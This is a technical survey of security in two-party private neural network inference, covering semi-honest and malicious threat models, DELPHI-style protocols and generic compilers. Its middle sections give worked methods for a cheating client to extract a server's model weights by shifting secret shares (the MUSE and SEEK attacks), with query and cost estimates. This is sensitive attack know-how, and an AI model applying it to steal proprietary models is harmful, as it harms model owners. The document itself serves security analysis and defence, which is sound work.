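# Semi-honest and malicious security in two-party private neural network inference, and what the upgrade costs

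## Semi-honest and malicious security, and how hybrid private inference works

Private neural network inference is a cryptographic technique that lets one party use another party's neural network while both keep their data private. A client holds an input x, such as a medical image, and a server holds the weights of a trained network M. At the end, the client learns the prediction M(x) and nothing about the weights beyond what the prediction reveals, while the server learns nothing about x. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) describes a hospital that has trained a network to detect an eye disease in retinal images and wants to sell its use. If the hospital distributes the network, it loses its product and may expose the patients whose images were used in training. If it runs an ordinary web service, customers must send it their images, which the hospital may not want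 to hold because of legal liability.

Most fast protocols for two-party private inference protect the parties only if both follow the protocol faithfully. Understanding what this condition covers requires a definition of security, and then a look at the messages exchanged in an actual protocol.

### Security by comparison with a trusted party

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real protocol with an ideal world that has an incorruptible third party. In the ideal world, the client sends the third party its input x, the server sends it the weights, and it computes M(x) and gives the result to the client. Lindell (2021) points out in *Secure Multiparty Computation* that an attacker in this ideal world can only choose its own input. A real protocol, which has no third party, counts as secure if an attacker who takes part in it can achieve only what an attacker could also achieve in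 the ideal world.

In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) reject defining security by a list of forbidden outcomes because nobody can tell when such a list is complete. Lindell gives a sealed auction as an example of an easy omission. With some encryption schemes, a bidder can turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning the first bid, so a list that covered only breaches of privacy would miss this attack.

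A semi-honest (also called honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it sees. Its "view" consists of its input, its random choices and every message it received. To prove a protocol secure against such a party, one constructs a simulator, an algorithm that gets only what the party would have in the ideal world and produces a fake view that no efficient algorithm can tell from a real one. The simulator gets x and M(x) for a semi-honest client, but only the weights for a semi-honest server, since the server receives no output. If such a simulator exists, the party learns nothing from the real messages that it could not have computed from what it has in the ideal world.

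A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way. Evans and colleagues list two changes that this forces on the definition. First, the comparison between the real and ideal worlds must include the honest party's output, because a cheater can now affect it. Second, the simulator must extract an input for the cheater, which may not be running the protocol on any well-defined input. Extraction means finding an input that the cheater could have sent to the trusted party with the same effect. A protocol with malicious security therefore limits a cheater to what it could achieve by running the protocol honestly on an input of its choice, or by stopping.

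No protocol can prevent a party from stopping early, so stopping needs separate treatment. In the ideal world the honest party always gets its output, but Lindell notes that for some two-party tasks, such as fair coin tossing, no protocol can guarantee even that both parties get their results or neither does. The usual target is therefore security with abort, which lets a cheater stop the protocol but not make an honest party accept a wrong result or leak more than its output. This concession matters little in private inference because only the client receives a result, and a server that wants to deny service can switch itself off. The danger is a selective failure, where whether the protocol aborts depends on a secret and the other party can see whether it aborted.

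All these guarantees hold except with a small probability, which two parameters control. The computational parameter λ, usually 128, measures how hard it is to break the encryption with offline computation. The statistical parameter ρ, usually 40, covers attacks that can be tried only once during the interaction, such as guessing a random check value. An attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^−ρ plus a term that is negligible in λ.

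The definition of malicious security also limits what it guarantees. The trusted party accepts any input, so a protocol that imitates it does too. Lindell gives the example of two people who compare salaries under a perfectly secure protocol, where one of them enters the largest number allowed. Likewise, a client can submit noise instead of a photograph, and a server can enter badly trained weights and charge for good ones. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this use of bad weights among the ways a server may be malicious, but a protocol without an extra quality check treats them as the server's legitimate input. A protocol can check inputs, for instance by requiring a signature on the input and verifying it inside the computation, but such checks add overhead.

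The definition also doesn't restrict what a party infers from its proper output. Two people who securely compute their average salary can each work out the other's salary from the average and their own. A client can approximate the server's model by sending many well-chosen queries and fitting its own network to the answers, as it could with an ordinary web service.

### The four tools

Additive secret sharing splits a secret number v into two shares, one per party, that add up to v modulo a fixed k-bit number. Each share alone is uniformly random, so it reveals nothing about v. The parties can add two shared values without communicating, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplying two shared values requires communication.

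Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computing on ciphertexts without decrypting them. The protocols here mostly need only a simple kind, in which adding Enc(a) and Enc(b) gives Enc(a + b), and anyone can multiply a ciphertext by a number they know. These two operations are enough for a server to multiply an encrypted vector by its own matrix.

A garbled circuit is an encrypted Boolean circuit. One party, the garbler, picks two random strings for every wire, called wire labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then encrypts each gate's truth table so that whoever holds one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one row, which gives one label for the output wire. The other party, the evaluator, works through the gates this way and sees only random strings until the end.

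The evaluator needs the labels for its own input bits. Asking for them openly would reveal the bits, and if the garbler sent both labels for every wire, the evaluator could run the circuit on many inputs. Oblivious transfer (OT) prevents both problems because the receiver, here the evaluator, obtains only one of the sender's two strings, and the sender does not learn which.

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply by a matrix of weights (a convolution is a special case), and non-linear ones, most often the ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. GAZELLE, by Juvekar and colleagues, introduced the idea of handling the two kinds of layer differently, with HE for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the ReLU. The number of multiplications in a matrix product grows quadratically with the input size, so a garbled circuit for it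 would be huge, but simple HE does this work well. A ReLU involves a comparison, which is awkward for HE, but its Boolean circuit grows only linearly with the input. On a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, GAZELLE took 3.6 seconds and 0.3 GB of online traffic, compared with 72 seconds and 6.2 GB for MiniONN, the most efficient of the earlier systems built on two-party computation. CryptoNets, which used only HE and had to replace the ReLU with squaring, took 297.5 seconds on a small network for handwritten digits that GAZELLE ran in 30 milliseconds.

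### One linear layer and one ReLU

In GAZELLE, the client encrypts its input x, and the server does its homomorphic work while the client waits. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) moves that work to a preprocessing phase, before the client's input is known, by encrypting a random mask instead of the input. For a layer with matrix L, a DELPHI-style protocol runs as follows.

Preprocessing:

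1. The client picks a random mask r and sends Enc(r).
2. The server picks a random s, computes Enc(Lr + s) and returns it. The client decrypts and keeps y = Lr + s.
3. The server garbles a circuit for the function ReLU(z − y) + r₂, where z will be the server's input and r₂ is the client's mask for the next layer. It sends the circuit to the client.
4. Through OT the client obtains the labels for its own two inputs, y and r₂.

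Online phase:

5. The client sends x + r. The server computes z = L(x + r) + s.
6. The server sends the labels for z. It made them itself, so this step needs no OT.
7. The client evaluates the circuit and returns the output labels, which the server decodes.

The masks cancel because z − y = L(x + r) + s − Lr − s = Lx. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, let L = 3, x = 2, r = 5 and s = 4. The client's y is 3·5 + 4 = 19. Online, it sends x + r = 7, the server computes z = 3·7 + 4 = 25, and the circuit works on 25 − 19 = 6, which equals Lx = 3·2. If r₂ is 8, the server decodes 6 + 8 = 14.

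The input to the next layer is x₂ = ReLU(Lx). The server now holds x₂ + r₂ and the client holds −r₂, which are additive shares of x₂. Because the server already has the masked value, the next layer can start at step 5. After the last linear layer, the server sends its share to the client, who subtracts to get M(x).

The online phase no longer uses homomorphic encryption, and the server's part of the linear layer is a plain matrix product that a graphics processor can run. In *DELPHI*, Lehmkuhl, Srinivasan and colleagues report that GAZELLE needs about 82 seconds and 600 MB per inference on ResNet-32, a 32-layer image classifier, while the rearranged protocol needs about 13 seconds and 350 MB. The figures for the rearranged protocol appear to cover only the online phase.

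The masks hide the weights and the input, but not the shape of the network. GAZELLE's client learns the number of layers and the size of each, and the server learns the size of the image.

### Where each party can deviate

Both systems assume semi-honest parties, and nearly every step above relies on the assumption.

| Step | What a malicious client can do | What a malicious server can do |
|---|---|---|
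| 1–2, homomorphic product | Send a malformed ciphertext in place of Enc(r) | Use a matrix other than the one it will use online, or return an unrelated ciphertext |
| 3, garbling | Nothing | Garble a different function |
| 4, OT | Enter other values than its real y and r₂ | Offer a junk string in place of one of the two labels |
| 5, masked input | Send any value; in the first layer this only changes x, which even malicious security allows | Compute z with other weights |
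| 6, server's labels | Nothing | Send labels for a value other than z |
| 7, returning the result | Return false labels, which it would have to guess | Carry on with a value other than the one it decoded |
| After the last layer | Nothing that affects the server | Send a false share, so that the client reads a wrong prediction |

The client's best opportunity to cheat is in step 4. In the numerical example, a client that enters 9 instead of 19 makes the circuit compute ReLU(16) instead of ReLU(6). The server cannot detect this because OT hides the receiver's choice, and nothing forces the client to enter the number it decrypted in step 2. In the middle of a deep network, such a shift generally matches no input x that the client could have given to a trusted party, so malicious security does not permit it. Clients can exploit these shifts to extract the model's weights. The client can cheat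 in the same way with r₂, which should equal the mask it encrypted for the next layer. To prevent this cheating, the server needs a way to ensure that the client uses its preprocessing values, such as a message authentication code on them.

Step 7 is safer, because the client gets only one label for each output wire and would have to guess a random λ-bit string to claim the opposite value. This protection requires the client to return labels. In a variant where the client decodes the result and returns an ordinary number, it can add any value to that number.

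Garbled circuits protect much better against a cheating evaluator than against a cheating garbler. Heath (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Authenticated Garbling* that protecting against the evaluator takes almost no extra work. Even a semi-honest evaluator might try on its own to decrypt truth table rows it isn't meant to open, so the encryption already has to prevent this. But a cheating garbler can turn an AND gate into an OR gate by changing two of the four rows, and the evaluator can't see the change because garbling is designed to hide the truth table.

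In a DELPHI-style protocol the server is the garbler, so a malicious server can see the client's private input. If it leaves out the "+ r₂" in step 3, it decodes x₂ without a mask. If its first matrix also just copies pixels and its circuit skips the ReLU, it decodes the client's image. The client sees random-looking labels, exactly as in an honest run.

If the client could recognise a bad label and abort, the crude version of the attack would fail, but a subtler one would still work. In step 4, the server offers a correct label for 0 and junk for 1 on a single bit of y. It then learns the bit from whether the client continues (0) or aborts (1). Because the server knows L and s, it can learn something about r from each bit of y, and r is all that masks x in x + r. Heath describes the same selective failure with a corrupted gate instead of a corrupted transfer. A protocol that protects the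 client must make bad garbling detectable and ensure that the moment of detection reveals nothing.

### Four threat models

Since the two columns of the table call for different defences, protocols differ in which of them they try to empty.

A protocol that assumes both parties are semi-honest addresses neither column. That assumption can still be reasonable. Evans and colleagues mention parties who trust each other to behave but cannot promise that nobody will break into their storage later. Two hospitals under contract might be an example. They add that semi-honest protocols are often the base for stronger ones, and most of the hardened inference protocols were developed this way.

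Client-malicious security means security against a malicious client and a semi-honest server. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for private inference, and SIMC, a later system by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, adopted it. The argument for it is that a service has one server but many clients, whose set-ups and incentives vary and who can easily stay anonymous, while a company with a reputation to protect is less likely to cheat. The right-hand column of the table is unchanged, so a client in this model still trusts the server with the secrecy of its input.

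In the reverse threat model, the server is malicious and the client is semi-honest. Dong and colleagues built Fusion for this setting, and one of the threats it addresses is a server that uses a poor-quality model. The setting suits a client who cannot risk a wrong answer, or who does not trust the operator to run the published code.

In the last model, either party may be malicious, and the protocol must protect whichever one is honest. Cryptographers ordinarily call this malicious security for two parties. Lindell also describes a compromise, security against covert adversaries, in which a cheater may succeed but is caught with a probability that the designers can set. This works where detection leads to a penalty, so it is poorly suited to clients who can return under another name.

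### The semi-honest assumption in 2026

*MUSE* (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021) divided the existing two-party protocols into two groups: fast, specialised protocols with semi-honest security, and slow, generic ones with malicious security. Several later protocols fall between these groups, but most new work still belongs to the first.

The best count covers systems for transformers, the architecture behind large language models. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 such systems published between 2022 and July 2026. They classed 55 as semi-honest and 4 as malicious, and could not tell for the other 3. They do not give these totals separately for two-party systems, but they label 27 of the 62 as two-party and another 16 as client-server. By their classification, at least 36 of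 those 43 assume semi-honest behaviour, because only seven of the 62 were not classed as semi-honest.

Two systems show how protocols depend on the semi-honest assumption. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs the matrix products of BERT- and GPT-2-style models under HE and the non-linear steps on additive shares, much as GAZELLE does. Its security theorem covers the whole pipeline, provided each component is secure against semi-honest parties. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and hides from the server which ones a token uses. At three points in its protocol for a mixture-of-experts layer, the client encrypts its share of an intermediate value and sends it to the server, which adds its own share and continues. No step checks that the client encrypted the share it actually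 held, so the protocol has the same weakness as step 4.

High overhead is the most likely reason for the habit. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who measured the performance of secure computation protocols across many workloads, name high overhead, "especially in the malicious setting", as a barrier to real-world use. Even semi-honest inference is slow and requires a lot of communication. Das and colleagues list 832 seconds and 5.6 GB of traffic per token for BumbleBee, a semi-honest two-party hybrid, on a language model with billions of parameters. They estimate that private inference on a 70-billion-parameter model costs three to five orders of magnitude more than ordinary inference.

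The choice of baselines may reinforce it. EncFormer and SecMoE both report their speed-ups against BumbleBee, and a system with malicious security would look slow in the same comparison. Papers seldom adjust their figures for this difference in security. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in the audit, 1,422 have conflicting assumptions about who may cheat or which parties take part.

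## How a client that deviates can extract the model

A protocol that assumes semi-honest clients leaves the server open to an attack that Lehmkuhl and colleagues published in 2021 together with MUSE, their defence against it. A client that enters false values in step 4 of a DELPHI-style protocol can recover the server's weights with far fewer queries than an attacker needs against an ordinary web service. The client only adds numbers to its own shares and subtracts them again, so it doesn't have to break any encryption.

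### Switching off the ReLU

ReLUs make it hard to work out a network's weights from its outputs because they turn every negative number into zero. Without them, the network would be a chain of matrix products, and a client could find the coefficients by solving linear equations.

Take a layer with the single weight −3 and the input 2. The product is −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Now suppose that the client adds 10 to its share of the product before the ReLU. The two shares add up to 4, so the ReLU returns 4. The client then subtracts 10 from its share of the result, and the shares add up to −6 again. In general, for any value v and any shift δ with v + δ ≥ 0,

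ReLU(v + δ) − δ = v.

The client never learns v. It only has to choose a δ large enough to make every likely value positive but small enough that the sum doesn't wrap around the modulus and count as negative.

In the DELPHI-style protocol, the client makes both changes in step 4. With L = −3, x = 2, r = 5 and s = 4, its proper inputs to the garbled circuit are y = −11 and a mask, say r₂ = 8. Online, the server computes z = −3·7 + 4 = −17. In an honest run, the circuit computes z − y = −6, applies ReLU and adds the mask, which gives 0 + 8 = 8. A cheating client enters −21 instead of −11 and −2 instead of 8. The circuit then computes ReLU(−17 + 21) − 2 = 2, which is −6 under the mask 8. The server decodes 2 instead of 8, but both numbers look equally random to it because it doesn't know the mask.

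If the client does this at every ReLU, the network computes only the product of its matrices, Lₙ···L₂L₁x, plus a constant from the biases.

### From a linear network to single weights

The product of the matrices does not determine each matrix. If the toy layer feeds a second layer with weight 5, the linear network multiplies its input by −15. A network with weights −1 and 15 would do the same, so the client needs a way to separate the layers.

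*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), a later attack on the same protocols, solves this problem with a second use of the shifts. A large negative shift forces the output of a ReLU to zero, whatever the value was. The client can then add any number to that zero and so choose the input to the next layer. In the toy network, the client shifts the first layer's value by −100, which makes the ReLU output 0, and then adds 1. The second layer multiplies 1 by 5, and the client reads 5 from the output. Dividing −15 by 5 gives the first weight, −3, so the client has found two weights with two queries.

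The same steps work on matrices. If the client feeds the last layer a vector with 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the output is one column of that layer's matrix, so a network with ten outputs reveals ten weights per query. For an earlier layer, the client keeps the values of ten neurons, forces the others to zero and solves ten linear equations, using the weights it has already recovered from later layers. This matches the rate Chen and Fan list for the MUSE attack, 1/n_c queries per weight, where n_c appears to be the number of outputs.

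Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack recovers the weights perfectly. An attacker who sees only ordinary predictions can't do that, because doubling all the weights into a ReLU and halving all the weights out of it leaves every prediction the same. For example, a weight of −3 into the ReLU and 5 out of it can't be distinguished from −6 and 2.5. Such an attacker can at best build a network that behaves identically. The client of a hybrid protocol can tell these pairs of weights apart because it can set the value between the layers.

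### Why the proofs do not cover it, and which protocols are exposed

A semi-honest security proof covers only a client that enters the values it actually received. A client that enters other values gets a different function of the weights, whose value M(x) does not determine. The proof does not cover this output, so the attack does not refute the proof.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to two properties. The client interacts with the server at every layer, and after each round the two parties hold additive shares of the layer's output. They list SecureML, MiniONN, GAZELLE, EzPC, DELPHI and CrypTFlow2 as protocols with both properties. The vulnerability depends little on how a protocol computes the ReLU. CrypTFlow2 replaces garbled circuits with a special comparison protocol, but Fang, Zheng and Gu note in *CRISP* (2026) that almost every operation in it would need an extra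 check against a malicious client. *CRISP* also alleges a separate leak in SIMC.

Chen and Fan expect their attack to work in essentially the same way on piecewise linear functions other than the ReLU. For a function such as swish, which is close to linear only over part of its input range, the client can push the function's input into that part. GELU, the usual activation in BERT and GPT-2, has a similar shape, so private transformer protocols that pass additive shares between layers are probably exposed too, although Chen and Fan tested only an image classifier.

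This attack does not work against non-interactive HE inference, such as CryptoNets, because the client never holds a share of an intermediate value that it could shift. The client sends one encrypted input, the server evaluates the whole network on ciphertexts, and the client decrypts one result. A single garbled circuit for the whole network would also prevent the attack, but the network's matrix products would make the circuit enormous.

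HE can still fail to protect the weights when the model's owner hands the computation to an outside server. *SONNI* describes a "Silver Platter" attack, in which a dishonest server sends the client the encrypted weights in place of a prediction, and the client decrypts them.

### How many queries the attack saves

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with the best black-box attack of the time, in which the attacker chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. That attack, from Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear except where some neuron's value crosses zero. The attacker searches for inputs that put one neuron exactly at zero and measures how the slope of the output changes there, which reveals the weights into that neuron up to a scaling factor. After recovering the first layer, the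 attacker removes its effect and repeats the process on the second.

The saving appears in two versions. In their abstract, Lehmkuhl and colleagues claim 22 to 312 times fewer queries, and in their conference slides 24 to 312 times fewer. The query counts that Carlini and colleagues published support the second range, if the MUSE attack needs one query per weight on a network with one output:

| Network (layer sizes) | Weights | Black-box queries | Black-box queries per weight |
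|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 ≈ 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 ≈ 2,970,000 | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 ≈ 371,000 | 92 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 2^17.8 ≈ 228,000 | 206 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^17.1 ≈ 140,000 | 227 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^16.0 ≈ 65,500 | 312 |

Carlini and colleagues list 420 parameters for the 10-20-20-1 network, but its layer sizes give 620 weights. The smallest and largest ratios are exactly 24 and 312. The 22 may come from a slightly different way of counting, but the difference is unimportant. All six networks are tiny by current standards, and the saving is greatest on the smallest of them, compared with 24 and 30 times on the two largest.

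The size of the networks the attack can extract matters more than this ratio. Lehmkuhl and colleagues say that the effort it requires grows with the number of parameters and not with depth, and that they ran it on networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times the parameters of those in the black-box work. Sixty times the largest network in the table would be about 6 million weights. The claim about depth is harder to accept. The deepest network in the table has four layers of weights, so 100 times deeper would mean hundreds of layers, but Chen and Fan give the MUSE attack a maximum depth of 10 and suggest that numerical errors limit it on very deep networks.

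Both research teams seem to have simulated the client's shifts instead of attacking a running protocol. Lehmkuhl and colleagues released the attack as Python scripts, separate from the Rust implementation of the cryptography, and Chen and Fan worked on a network in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The difference matters little, because the algebra of additive shares guarantees that the shifts would have the intended effect in a running protocol.

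### When the server returns only a label

The MUSE attack needs the network's output scores, one number per class. A server could try to stop it by computing the winning class inside the protocol and revealing only that label. Chen and Fan designed the SEEK attack for this case.

The client first looks for an input and shifts that give two classes equal scores, so that a tiny change in either score decides the label. It then tests one ReLU at a time. Suppose the value entering the ReLU is −6. The client adds a shift η before the ReLU and gradually increases it. While η is below 6, the ReLU still returns 0 and the tie holds. Once η passes 6, the tie breaks, and the client learns that the value was −6. If the value is positive, the client subtracts η before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, and the tie breaks when η exceeds the value. Once the client can read values this way, it sets the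 inputs to a layer as before and calculates the weights from the layer's outputs.

On ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, Chen and Fan needed an average of 45.8 queries per parameter. The average relative error was about 0.004% for weights and smaller for biases. Depth doesn't limit the method, because the client only tests whether a tie has broken, and it can attack the layers in any order or in parallel. Shuffling the values within a layer before each ReLU would increase the attacker's work only by a constant factor, so Chen and Fan regard client-malicious protocols, or protocols that expose no intermediate values, as the systematic remedies.

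### What the attack would cost in practice

Query counts matter to an attacker because a service may charge for each query and may notice a client who sends too many, as cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) explains. In private inference, each query is also slow. Suppose a network has a million weights and ten outputs, and each inference takes 13 seconds and 350 MB, as in DELPHI's online phase on ResNet-32. At a tenth of a query per weight, the MUSE attack would take 100,000 queries, or about 15 days and 35 TB of traffic. If the server revealed only labels, SEEK would need about 46 million queries, or 19 years and 16 petabytes on a single connection. Preprocessing would add more time and traffic.

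Hiding the scores and limiting the query rate are therefore easy and useful ways to hinder extraction. At 1,000 queries a day, the first attack would take 100 days. But a limit per account is weak against clients who can open many accounts, and SEEK in particular is easy to divide among them. The server can only count queries, not check them for suspicious content as an ordinary web service can, because the protocol hides what they contain.

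An attacker who wants a working copy rather than the exact weights can get one with fewer queries by training a network on the server's answers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models*, distinguish attacks that aim for accuracy on the task, as this one does, from attacks that aim to reproduce the original model. In Chen and Fan's comparison, the better methods of training a copy this way use less than one query per parameter. These methods work against any service that answers queries, including one with full malicious security. Having the exact weights still makes it easier to reconstruct training data or craft inputs that fool the model.

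Exact black-box extraction has also improved since MUSE. The 2020 attack needed only polynomially many queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Security Boulevard's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a successor that runs in polynomial time, which its developers demonstrated on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. This weakens the argument that only a cheating client can extract deep networks. However, Carlini and colleagues assumed outputs computed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, whereas private inference usually uses much lower precision, which should make small changes in slope harder to measure.

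Carlini and colleagues conclude from their results that predictions can reveal a lot about a small network, although work on secure inference often assumes they reveal little. The slides for Carlini's (2020) talk on the attack end with the advice "Don't put neural networks in your ideal functionalities", the title of a talk he attributes to Jagielski. An ideal functionality is the task that the security definition assigns to a trusted party. If a client can recover the weights from M(x) over many queries, a protocol that reveals only M(x) can't keep them secret. Client-malicious security prevents the faster attack that uses the shares, but it doesn't prevent black-box extraction from the predictions.

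### Malicious clients of non-interactive HE

Non-interactive HE gives the client no shares to shift, so a malicious client can only attack through the inputs it encrypts. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) studies such a client, but its attack aims to make the model give a wrong answer, not to extract the model. For example, the client might try to get a face-recognition system to accept a stranger as an administrator. The client encrypts an image, reads the scores, changes the image slightly and keeps the change if the scores move in the right direction. It starts with changes to the image's broad, low-frequency patterns, which succeed more often.

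Xue and colleagues say that the attack needs 3 to 8 times fewer queries than earlier ones, but their main results show a smaller saving. The attack needed 201.5 queries on average to force a chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, compared with about 302 for the two earlier attacks, a factor of 1.5. When any wrong label would do, all three needed about 100. Queries per image were limited to 300 for chosen labels and 100 for any wrong label, which may hide part of the difference. The gain in success rate is clearer. For chosen labels, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, compared with at most 74% for the earlier ones.

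This client follows the protocol at every step, encrypting well-formed images and reading the results it is entitled to. It could do the same with the trusted party of the ideal world, so malicious security offers no protection, and neither would MUSE's checks on the client's shares. In RobPI, the server instead adds random noise to the scores so that the client often misjudges whether a change helped. With noise added in training as well, 92% of attacks aimed at a chosen label failed on CIFAR-10, as did 63% of those aimed at any wrong label. When the client sent each image three times and averaged the answers, the failure rate for chosen-label attacks fell to 84%.

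## Cut-and-choose, zero-knowledge proofs and other generic compilers

Cryptographers had general methods for turning a semi-honest protocol into one with malicious security long before anyone attacked private inference through its shares. These methods are called compilers, and most are poorly suited to DELPHI-style protocols. Cut-and-choose protects the client, but the client is the main suspected attacker in this setting. Zero-knowledge proofs have to cover cryptographic computations far larger than the network's own arithmetic.

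### Cut-and-choose

Cut-and-choose makes a garbler send many copies of a circuit before it knows which ones the evaluator will inspect. In its classic form it works as follows:

1. The garbler makes s garbled circuits for the same function, each with fresh labels, and sends them all.
2. The evaluator picks half of them at random. The garbler reveals every label in those circuits, and the evaluator checks that they compute the agreed function. If one doesn't, it aborts.
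3. The evaluator runs the other circuits on its input and takes the majority output.

A garbler can cheat only if its bad circuits all escape inspection and make up a majority of the circuits evaluated. With s circuits in total, the probability of this is at most about 2^(−0.311s), so an error of 2^−40 requires 128 circuits.

The evaluator must take the majority output and hide any disagreement between the circuits, even though a disagreement proves that the garbler cheated. Aborting would create a selective failure. For example, the garbler could include one bad circuit that outputs garbage when the evaluator's first input bit is 0 and works properly otherwise. This circuit escapes inspection half the time, and an abort would then reveal that the bit is 0.

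A later design removes the need for a majority. If two circuits give different outputs, the evaluator holds contradictory output labels, which an honest garbler would never have provided. The evaluator enters these labels as proof of cheating into a second, much smaller secure computation, which reveals the garbler's entire input to the evaluator. The evaluator then computes the correct output itself, and the garbler can't tell whether it has done so. Cheating now succeeds only if every inspected circuit is good and every evaluated one is bad. The evaluator tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to inspect or evaluate it, so with s circuits the chance of this is 2^−s. An error of 2^−ρ therefore takes ρ circuits plus the second computation. For ρ = 40, that means 40 circuits instead of 128.

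Forty copies still require a lot of communication. Half-gates, a standard semi-honest garbling scheme, uses 2λ bits per AND gate, or 32 bytes when λ = 128. If a network has 100,000 ReLUs and each ReLU circuit has 200 AND gates, one set of circuits takes 640 MB, and 40 sets take about 26 GB for a single inference.

Some variants of cut-and-choose need fewer bits per gate. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks*, report that cut-and-choose takes on the order of ρλ bits per gate, or ρλ/log C in the versions that benefit from a large circuit of C gates. These versions check many small pieces together, which would suit a neural network because its ReLU circuits are all alike. The server could garble a large pool of these circuits, let the client open a random part of it and combine the rest in small groups. Authenticated garbling,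 the successor to cut-and-choose, needs no extra copies.

### Why it fits a hybrid protocol badly

In a DELPHI-style protocol the server garbles and the client evaluates, so cut-and-choose protects the client from the server but doesn't stop the client from extracting the model. If the client enters the same false y in all 40 circuits, the opened circuits pass inspection and the evaluated ones all give the same shifted result. Swapping the roles wouldn't help, because a garbler can choose its own input too.

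Even against a malicious server, cut-and-choose covers only the garbling in step 3. The server can safely open a garbled circuit because the function is public and nobody will use the opened copy again. The homomorphic product in step 2 contains the weights L and the mask s, so opening it to show that the server computed Lr + s would reveal L, which the protocol is meant to protect. The server could also pass every inspection in step 3 and then compute z with different weights in step 5.

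The client's ciphertext in step 1 is easier to check this way, since r is only a random mask. The client could send many encrypted masks, open some and use the rest. This would show that its ciphertexts were well formed, but it wouldn't bind the client to the y it later decrypts.

Cut-and-choose also normally lets the evaluator read the output. Here the output x₂ + r₂ belongs to the server, and the client knows r₂, so if the client could decode the outputs of the copies to compare them, it would learn the intermediate value x₂. Using the same output labels in every copy would let the client compare the outputs without decoding them, but opening one copy would then reveal what the labels in all the others mean. The circuit could instead add a mask known only to the server, together with an authentication code to stop the client from altering the number before returning it, but this would enlarge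 every copy.

### Selective failure in the transfers

Inspecting circuits also doesn't prevent the selective failure described earlier, in which the server offers one invalid label in the oblivious transfers of step 4. The client can't continue with an invalid label because it needs the correct one to evaluate the circuit.

The usual defence is to make the abort independent of the real input. The client replaces each input bit b with, say, 41 random bits whose XOR is b, and the circuit begins by XORing them back together. If the server spoils one label in one transfer, the client aborts with probability 1/2 whether b is 0 or 1. The abort probability is also independent of b if the server spoils up to 40 of the transfers. The server can make the abort depend on b only by tampering with all 41, and then the probability of an abort differs between b = 0 and b = 1 by 2^−40.

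XOR gates add almost no overhead in modern garbling, so the main overhead is the extra oblivious transfers. Codes that share random bits among many input bits reduce the number of transfers.

Heath describes how authenticated garbling applies a similar idea inside the circuit. The garbler can still corrupt part of a gate, but whether the evaluator uses that part depends on a random value that neither party knows. The garbler therefore learns nothing about the evaluator's input from an abort.

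### The Goldreich-Micali-Wigderson compiler

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published the most general compiler in 1987. Each party first commits to its input, and the parties choose their randomness in a way that neither can control. Every message then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the protocol, given the committed values and the messages so far. A malicious party can therefore only follow the protocol or stop. Since the semi-honest protocol was already secure against a party that follows it, the compiled protocol is also secure against a malicious one.

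This method could cover every step of a DELPHI-style protocol:

| Step | What the sender would have to prove | What the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client: the ciphertext is a proper encryption of some r | Encryption |
| 2 | Server: the reply encrypts Lr + s, for committed L and s | Homomorphic evaluation |
| 3 | Server: the circuit is a correct garbling of the agreed function | Garbling |
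| 4 | Client: it requests labels for the real y and r₂ | Decryption and the receiver's part of OT |
| 4 | Server: it offers the right pair of labels for each bit | The sender's part of OT |
| 6 | Server: the labels stand for z, computed with the same L and s | A matrix product and the choice of labels |

As explained earlier, step 5 needs no proof in the first layer, and in step 7 the labels themselves prevent cheating. If the client is malicious and the server is semi-honest, only the two client rows matter.

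The table also shows why the method is inefficient. A general zero-knowledge proof works on a circuit that checks the statement, and these statements are about cryptographic algorithms, not about the ReLU. In the basic garbling scheme that Heath presents, an AND gate has four rows, each masked with two outputs of a pseudorandom function, so proving that one gate is correct means proving eight evaluations of that function. If the function is AES, which takes about 6,400 AND gates, the proof must cover some 50,000 AND gates for each one in the ReLU. Better garbling schemes need fewer evaluations, but the proof must still cover the cipher's circuit.

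For decades, these costs gave the compiler a reputation as purely theoretical. Abascal, Faghihi Sereshgi and colleagues (2020) challenged that view in *Is the Classical GMW Paradigm Practical?*, with the first implementation of a malicious two-party protocol designed along these lines. The garbler publishes one garbled circuit and a much shorter proof that it is correct, and the evaluator doesn't have to be online at that point. Once the inputs are known, the remaining work depends mostly on their length, not on the size of the circuit.

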